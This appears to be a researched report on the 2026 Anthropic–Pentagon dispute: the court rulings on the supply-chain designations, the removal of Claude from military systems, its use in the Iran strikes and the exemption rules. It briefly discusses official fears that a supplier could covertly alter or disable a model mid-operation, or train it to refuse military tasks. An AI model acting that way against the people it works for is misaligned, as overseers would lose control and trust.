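Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Nobody could check this estimate, because Lin's injunction came four weeks after the post. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but by then the injunction was protecting the company.

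### The California ruling

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation while the case went on. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it had said, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin replied that the Supreme Court has recognised that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, and that the limits on military AI are one such matter.

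The best evidence of motive came from the government's justification. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote the four-page risk memo that Hegseth relied on. In it, he said the talks had grown from a manageable disagreement into an "unacceptable national security threat", partly because Anthropic had used them for "public relations" and dealt with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Because these complaints were part of the official reasoning, they would be harder for a court to dismiss as irrelevant to the decision than a stray insult from an official.

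The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin found this unproven. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances, and nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

She also relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation. That inference seems weak, because on 24 February Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused, which suggests that signing would have prevented it.

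Michael also gave reasons that had little to do with publicity. He said that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated at the meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, the complaint about a veto is stronger than the written policy suggests, because an officer might have to make that call in the middle of an operation. Lin noted that the record contained no other evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role.

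Michael's other example was a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic itself filed press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude. The question understandably alarmed officials, but Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation.

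Lin did not think any of this made Anthropic an "adversary" under Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly refused to accept a contract term. Nor did she think a supplier's stubbornness or awkward questions amounted to sabotage. The government had also stopped defending Michael's most serious claim, that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation.

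Hegseth had skipped required steps as well. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contained no discussion of any. He sent congressional committees six identical letters without the explanation the law requires. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael assessed it while negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

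The dates suggest that officials wrote the reasons to fit a decision Hegseth had already made. He announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael's memo is dated the following Monday.

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. She drew on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have given a company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin saw no urgency that could excuse denying Anthropic the same. The White House was by then discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

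Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown this. A president may therefore still be able to give such an order for a legitimate reason and through a fair process. Lin also ruled for several agencies on one of the procedural claims, because they had taken only temporary steps or none. But she cancelled the Section 3252 designation, granted a permanent injunction and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause.

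The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supports the administration's position, accepted Lin's point that judges can still review a decision made on national security grounds. Joel Thayer, one of its senior fellows, objected that she had undervalued what the military must be able to demand of a supplier it depends on. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a good argument for replacing such a supplier, but a much weaker one for telling truck-repair firms to stop using Claude for their email.

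### The D.C. Circuit ruling

In the other case, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's FASCSA designation while they considered the case, but agreed to decide it quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

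At the 19 May hearing, Katsas and Rao seemed inclined to accept the government's view of the technology. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Lin later noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. So opacity alone cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its rivals.

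On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as starting from the words "any person" and "manipulate". The majority reasoned that Anthropic's training shapes what each version of Claude will and won't do, so if that training could lead Claude to refuse a military task, Anthropic may be manipulating the product so as to deny its function. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had answered that it has no remote switch, but the majority thought this missed the point, because the Pentagon will keep needing new versions.

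This reading has a serious argument behind it. If a model refuses an order in battle, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same danger whether its supplier is a foreign agent or a company acting on principle. Congress also used the word "adversary" in the earlier law but "any person" in the later one, and the change was presumably deliberate.

But on this reading nearly every AI supplier is a potential supply-chain risk, since they all train their models and release new versions. OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" formula, but it may fit the definition even better than Anthropic does, because it can update the safety software on its models while the military is using them.

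The requirement to consider less intrusive measures would be the remaining check, but the majority did not apply it strictly. It held that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty. Lin had found that Hegseth's identical statement under Section 3252 was empty boilerplate.

Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had still been heard. The Pentagon sent the company its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. But Hegseth had already told the public that his decision was final, so Anthropic was unlikely to persuade him three months later, in the middle of a lawsuit. The majority also held that the need to move quickly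 allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before it.

The judges agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But they concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because lawyers often interpret a general word in a list by the words around it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

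Frazier (2026) also sides with the narrower reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*. He criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply-chain security, but the phrase "any person" gives the majority's reading some basis in the text, so it is not just a pretext for deference.

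### How both rulings can stand

The cases concern separate designations under separate laws. Neither court is above the other, and Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority over challenges like Anthropic's under FASCSA. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight* that the two sides were still arguing in early September over whether Lin's decision should carry weight in the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, but held that they did not settle what the broader law allows.

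| Measure | Legal basis | Court that reviewed it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | No statute named | California | Most of the agencies sued may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | California | Struck down |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Pentagon procurement law | California | Cancelled |
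| Designation under FASCSA | Government-wide procurement law | D.C. Circuit | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In practice, a civilian agency such as the Treasury can use Claude again. Defence contractors can use it for non-military work, but they can't build it into what they supply to the Pentagon. Anthropic's win in California therefore protected its commercial business much more than its place in military systems.

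The two courts disagreed about the facts. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. Lin found that he was retaliating against Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a refused contract term. They differed partly because they considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit majority asked about Anthropic's support for regulation, whereas Lin looked at its public defence of the two limits and its criticism of the Pentagon. The speech Lin considered is much harder to separate from the refusal, and Michael's memo mentions it. On this point, Lin's account fits the evidence better.

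They also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no reason why the Pentagon could not have heard Anthropic first. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, decides when to install a new one, and had shown no particular need for haste. The six months it allowed for removing Claude also suggest that a few weeks of notice would have done little harm, though a military can urgently want to stop depending on a product and still need time to replace it.

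The ruling may change contractors' behavior in ways it does not legally require. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that companies assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a firm with both military and civilian customers, that may be cheaper than proving which projects have used Claude. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* adds that suppliers may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had left contractors less certain of their position.

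### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. Full courts reserve en banc rehearings for cases that raise questions of exceptional importance or conflict with earlier decisions, and Anthropic says its case does both.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's main arguments. The company says the majority gave Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when they have no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. *Hesai* could help with the second argument, because in that case the same court refused to presume that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The government can answer that Anthropic,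 unlike Hesai, did get a hearing before the judges ruled.

A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief in support. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports their argument that the stated security risk was a pretext, since the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal reasons. They add that the Pentagon never explained why it should be able to carry out mass surveillance of Americans, or how it could do so lawfully. They also write that it has not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to keep its military use of AI within international law.

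Because these challenges can go only to the D.C. Circuit, they wrote, "No other court can revisit" the ruling. A mistake about FASCSA would therefore last until the full D.C. Circuit, the Supreme Court or Congress corrected it.

Under the appeals courts' rules, the other side may answer a rehearing petition only if the judges ask for a response. The Pentagon declined to comment, and Bot Mutiny had seen no reply from the government by 14 October. The government would presumably defend the ruling with the argument that won in September, that Congress chose broad words and that judges should not second-guess the defence secretary about which software is safe to rely on in war.

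In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. Three cases are not many to predict from, but the dissent and the breadth of the majority's reading also make a rehearing plausible. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have decided. Even if it agrees, the designation will probably stay in force in the meantime, because the judges refused in April to suspend it.

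The California case is also unfinished. On 2 April, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court. Both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

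## How was Claude removed from military systems?

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, from Trump's order on 27 February to its statement in early October that the work was done. Installing a different model takes minutes, but it took months to find out where Claude was running, get replacements approved for classified work and rebuild the tools people had made around it. The military used Claude in a war during this period. Accounts still conflict about when Maven stopped using it.

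### How the deadline moved

| Date | Who gave the order | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth, on X | Anthropic to hand over its services within six months, by 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer | Removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
| 2 April | The same officer, in a second memo | Removal within 180 days, by 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force | Its own units to carry out the memo |
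| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory | Its contractors to report by 1 August and finish removal by 1 September |

In his post, Hegseth told contractors to end all business with Anthropic "effective immediately" but also gave the company six months to transfer its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). These instructions conflicted, because Palantir could not cut ties immediately and also keep Claude running in Maven until August.

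Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, followed the announcement with a memo on 6 March ordering commanders to remove Anthropic's products. The memo, described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, applied to all the Pentagon's systems and networks, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, though Claude was not necessarily running in all of them. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. Only Davies could grant exemptions.

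Her second memo copied the first almost word for word and restarted the 180 days. The one important change, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon did not answer the outlet's questions. It most likely dropped the phrase because Judge Lin had suspended the Section 3252 designation a week earlier. Lin had left the Pentagon free to choose its own software, so a memo that only told staff to stop using a product was much easier to defend than one that repeated the label.

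The order then moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, seven weeks after the second memo. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which runs the service's research programmes, wrote to its contractors seven weeks later, in July. It set its deadline four weeks before the Pentagon's to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had already heard from the laboratory, but any that first learned of the requirement from the July notice had 23 days to report and 54 to finish, although the Pentagon had nominally allowed 180.

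### Finding where Claude was running

The Pentagon did not know how much it used Claude. In late February it was asking its commands to describe their use, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). Emil Michael had called Indo-Pacific Command "probably one of the premier users", though this was his impression rather than a count. Use was presumably hard to track in large part because Claude had come inside products sold by Palantir and other companies.

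The same problem was harder for contractors. The laboratory's notice covered products and services from Anthropic and its "affiliated offices or entities" anywhere in a contractor's systems. Software companies often build on each other's services, so a customer may not know which AI model a product uses.

An engineering firm that designs aircraft parts for the Air Force might, for example, buy a document-search tool from a small software company that sends each search to a cloud service running Claude. The firm would have no contract with Anthropic, and its staff would never see Claude's name. To report accurately, the firm would have to ask the software company, which might have to ask its own suppliers. It would then have to do the same for every other program it uses on Air Force work. Contractors entered their findings in an online form, so the Pentagon's knowledge of their Claude use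 depended on how thoroughly each one had looked.

Pentagon developers widely used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report of 19 March on the website of the radio station WDEZ. Programs written with the tool keep working after it is removed. A ban on Anthropic's "products or services" clearly covers Claude Code, but it is much less clear that it covers every program the tool helped to write. If it did, companies would need to know which lines of their software came from Claude, and many probably keep no such record.

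Some suppliers acted before any formal notice reached them. Ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were already replacing Claude in their military work in early March, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Large companies with many civilian customers had more reason to separate military from civilian work. Microsoft concluded that it could continue working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

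### Choosing and approving a replacement

The Pentagon started testing other models in early March. It recruited 25 "power users", who already relied heavily on its AI tools, from five regional commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official described the tests in a Bloomberg report published by The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), but gave no scores or rankings. A group of 25 can show which models experienced operators like to work with, but it is too small to show how often each model makes rare but serious mistakes.

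The agreements of 1 May then opened the classified networks to models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, among others. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists the main suppliers. Each model still had to pass a security review before it could run on the networks.

Claude had been unusually easy to install. A defence official told Defense One that it ran well on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, xAI worked with Oracle, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. For some uses, replacing Claude could therefore mean changing the cloud host or adapting the new model to Amazon's systems before the security review could begin.

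Estimates of how long the removal would take varied widely. Defense One's sources said it would take at least three months and perhaps twelve or more. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification alone could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving the operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

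The Pentagon finished in about seven months, so the longest estimates were too pessimistic. Saunders was describing normal procedure, but in this case senior officials badly wanted the change, several large companies wanted the work, and Hegseth's January memo had created a board that could waive requirements not set by law. It is unclear whether the Pentagon saved time by putting more people on the approvals or by checking less.

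### Rebuilding the tools around the model

"It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir's software sends a request to a model and receives text back, so administrators can send the same request to a different model. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said Claude sat "on top" of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to weapons. Palantir could therefore replace it without changing the sensors and databases underneath.

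Claude was difficult to remove because people had written instructions for it. Maven contained many prompts (the written instructions a model receives with a task) and many workflows (chains of automated tasks). Two people familiar with the platform said these were built using Anthropic's tools, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The tests with power users showed why, as different models gave different answers to the same prompt and users got better results when they reworded it for each model.

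Replacing the model can introduce errors even in a simple workflow. Suppose analysts use Claude to read each day's intelligence reports and list every sighting of a missile launcher, with the time and map position, so that another program can plot the sightings. A new model given the same instruction might report some times in the local time zone and leave out sightings it classifies as doubtful. The software would keep running, but the map would show some launchers at the wrong hour and omit others. To catch this, somebody has to run old reports through the new model, compare the results with answers that analysts have already checked, reword the instruction and try again. A command with hundreds of workflows has to repeat this process for each one.

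Operators also had to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and reconsider how they shared information in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely, according to Defense One's sources. Some developers had built agents, programs that use a model to carry out several steps without supervision, to search very large collections of data. They told Reuters that changing models would mean losing these agents too.

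The last step was retraining the staff. People who have used a model for months learn, for example, which questions it answers badly and which results need a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it early in the transition. Staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to relearn. A new model can pass every technical test and still mislead people who are used to the old one, so this risk is easy to overlook.

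### Resistance inside the Pentagon

Many staff did not want to stop using Claude. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because it came just as they had persuaded operators to trust AI. One official said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Some staff were delaying the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. Others had already lost access and were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

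Agencies and contractors also had reason to delay. Contractors had to decide whether to move quickly to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back if the two sides settled. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that if a court reversed the policy, agencies and contractors might have to undo much of the work they were rushing to finish.

The senior official who described the tests in May gave a more positive account, saying that power users had resisted other models less than the Pentagon expected. The official had an obvious interest in saying so, and contractors with systems built on Claude had an interest in complaining. But the two accounts are compatible, because the power users tried the new models while Maven still had Claude and so didn't have to do without it.

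### Civilian agencies

Trump's order covered the whole government, but it had much less effect outside the Pentagon. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters in March that the agency would delay its phase-out, hoping for an agreement before the six months ran out. Lin suspended the order on 26 March, after 27 days.

Some agencies had apparently hardly started, since she found in August that several had taken only temporary steps or none. The Star reported that other parts of the government were using Anthropic's models by late May, so the removal was a short interruption for at least part of the civilian government. The Pentagon continued its own removal under the April memo.

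### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. US Central Command used Claude in the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). This use did not break the order, which gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude.

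Reports differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance during the planning, and that the AI tools assessed strikes afterwards. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A source with direct knowledge told CBS News that Claude's main task was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them.

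These accounts are consistent if Maven as a whole produced the lists and Claude helped analysts read the material behind them. But the division between those roles is not entirely clear, because a summary that highlights one building and omits another can influence what gets listed, even if the model never proposes a target.

The pace of the war made this influence more important. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", but at that pace they have little time to check the material a model has summarised for them.

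The military kept using Claude for months. Stanley confirmed in mid-March that operations in Iran still relied on Anthropic's products, and Bloomberg reported in late May that the military depended heavily on Claude in Maven for its classified operations there.

In its legal complaint of 9 March, Anthropic cited press reports that the Pentagon had attacked Iran with the "very same tools" within hours of the measures against the company. The argument has some force, because Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" in the first memo but let those warfighters go on using Claude in combat for up to six months. The government could answer that removing Claude in the middle of a campaign, with no replacement ready, would have been even more dangerous.

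### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, an American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, many of them children. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

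The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The school building once belonged to a naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, according to the Post's analysis of satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and a designated office is supposed to keep each entry up to date. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them. Nobody involved in the strike saw it, because the systems holding the information did not communicate with each other, as The Decoder recounts from a Los Angeles Times report. CNN's sources said senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence before the strikes (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

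The role of AI is much less certain. In March a former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said it would be surprising if the site had not already been on an older target list. According to the summary by Калинин (2026) in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Bloomberg investigation published in September blamed outdated data, old satellite images and the use of Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. This makes Maven's involvement more likely, but it doesn't show whether Claude contributed, because Maven also relies on databases and image-recognition software. An analysis described in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part.

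If the error was in the database, a different language model would have received the same wrong entry. A model with access to the analyst's note might have caught the mistake, since comparing scattered documents is one of the tasks the military wanted Claude for. On the present evidence, the strike is a stronger argument for updating records and checking them carefully than for or against removing Claude.

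The Pentagon has its own findings, in a report that investigators from outside Central Command submitted in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years, according to the television station KEYT. Members of Congress demanded the report's release in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published it in late October. That month David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not rule out a bad recommendation from software earlier in the process.

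### When did the Pentagon finish?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work in Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say what the 90% measured. It could be users, separate systems or the volume of requests, and each would imply a different amount of remaining work.

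The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The original plan to stop using them by the end of August had failed because Claude was in so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report. But the BBC's sources said people had been using Claude the week before, including in Maven.

Those sources contradict what Michael said about Maven, but they do not prove that the Pentagon missed its deadline. The week before 5 October began on 28 September, so some of that use could have fallen on the last two permitted days.

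Other evidence supports part of Michael's account. Maven still depended heavily on Claude in late May, and by June the government had disclosed that a version of Grok had also run there. If "months ago" means July or earlier, Palantir must have moved most of the work in early summer, which is fast but possible with another model already in place. Michael also had a reason to describe the job as nearly over, because the D.C. Circuit was still considering the case and he was arguing in public that the military had done well without Anthropic.

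Most plausibly, Maven's main tools switched away from Claude in the summer, while some users or commands kept it until the end of September. "Transitioned" may have meant that a replacement was working, even if Claude was still in use. Anthropic probably could not settle the question because it cannot see military users' activity. Contractors' use is even harder to verify. The Pentagon can check its own networks, but it relies largely on thousands of companies to report on theirs, and some of them may still not know that a program they use sends its questions to Claude.

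## Who may be exempted from a removal order, and on what conditions?

Two documents from 2026 let officials make exceptions for Anthropic. When Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the removal of Claude on 6 March, she kept the power to exempt particular activities that met a narrow test. Three months later, in NSPM-11, President Trump set a much looser test for agency heads to keep working with companies whose contracts they would otherwise have to end.

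Exemptions from a removal order differ from the national security exclusions in general AI rules. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies manage their AI, but does not cover AI in national security systems. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exclusions are permanent, and nobody has to apply for them. They concern how an agency manages its AI rather than whose AI it may use, so a military unit outside the scope of M-25-21 still had to remove Claude.

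### The test in the March memo

Davies wrote that she would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News. She could grant them "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Meeting every condition did not entitle a unit to an exemption, because Davies promised only to consider it.

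The exemption applied to individual activities, so a command might keep Claude for one task and lose it for another. Pentagon acquisition rules have long called an information system "mission-critical" if its loss would stop combat operations or direct support for them. If Davies meant the same thing by the term, an applicant had to show that the work would stop without Claude, not just slow down.

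The work also had to support operations directly. An analyst who uses Claude to summarise intercepted messages for officers planning that night's strikes would easily meet this condition, but a programmer who uses it to build a supply-tracking tool for the same officers to use next year probably would not.

"No viable alternative" is the hardest condition to apply, because the available alternatives changed from month to month. In March Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the classified networks, so almost any classified use could have met the condition. By September other models were running in Maven. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster" than both ChatGPT and Claude. Michael was defending his own policy, but by then a Maven unit would have struggled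 to argue that it had no alternative.

An alternative can be viable even if it is considerably worse. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an email inbox. The government systems were slower, but they could still be used to do the work. An excellent model is not a viable alternative for a unit until someone approves it for the unit's network.

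The applicant also had to submit a "comprehensive risk mitigation plan", which is hard to write without knowing which risk it should reduce. Davies warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, and a unit could respond by isolating Claude from other systems, having staff check its answers and refusing new versions until someone had tested them. It could do much less about the complaint that Anthropic itself was untrustworthy; the best it could offer was evidence that the company could not access the system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, for example, that the military version of Claude has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but that Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block or alter an answer.

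Davies alone could approve an exemption, which made consistent decisions more likely and stopped each service from protecting its favourite tools. But she had ordered the removal, so she had some reason to resist exceptions. She might also have faced a backlog. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper to expect "a flurry of waiver requests", because most vendors would find it very hard to certify that nothing from Anthropic remained in their supply chains. Neither CBS News nor Alper reported a deadline for her decisions or a maximum length for an exemption.

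Davies also told officials to prioritise removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. A mission's importance was therefore both a reason to remove Claude early and a condition for keeping it. A commander could follow both instructions by starting with the most important systems and applying for an exemption only where removal would leave a gap.

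The exemption clause presumably survived in her nearly identical second memo of 2 April.

### Contractors had no clear way to apply

Applications had to come from a Pentagon "component", such as a military service, command or agency. A contractor that depended on Claude would therefore have needed its military customer to apply. Some contractors may not have known this was possible. In a one-page April notice, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), the drone manufacturer General Atomics told its suppliers to review the memo and comply, but did not mention exemptions.

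Some main contractors added to the problem by writing forms for their subcontractors that did not allow for exemptions. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's guide to the demands contractors were receiving in July, describes forms with two choices. The subcontractor could certify, after a full audit, that it had no Anthropic products, or it could attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. A subcontractor whose customer had obtained an exemption could not truthfully certify this and had no reason to plan a removal. Many of the longer questionnaires also cited the False Statements Act, under which a knowingly false answer can be a crime.

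An exemption from Davies may not have been enough for a contractor, because Hegseth's FASCSA designation was a separate legal measure with its own contract clauses. According to Mayer Brown, contractors bound by those clauses generally have to report a covered use within three business days of finding it and plan how to reduce the risk. Davies could suspend her own order, but it is unclear whether an exemption from it would also suspend those duties.

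### The waiver in NSPM-11

In section 3(b) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the heads of other agencies with national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. Part of that policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or to change it significantly without the government's approval. The instruction also covers subcontractors, and Anthropic was involved in Maven as a subcontractor.

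Trump did not name Anthropic in his AI memo, but the AI and legal experts Breaking Defense interviewed for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* agreed that the dispute had shaped it.

The same officials "may establish a waiver process" for limited exceptions, but they do not have to, and staff at an agency without one have no clear procedure to follow. Where a process exists, the agency head must find that the relationship with the company is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". This is much easier to satisfy than Davies's test, because an agency head could reasonably call a relationship necessary if the company's model is clearly better than its rivals' models, even if those would be adequate.

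Trump listed four kinds of exception, as examples:

- **Operational imperatives.** This comes closest to Davies's test, since it covers work that a current operation needs.
- **Test and evaluation.** An agency could study a model that it does not use in operations, perhaps to learn what an enemy could do with something similar.
- **Threat intelligence sharing.** An agency could exchange warnings about hackers with an AI company, possibly without using its models at all.
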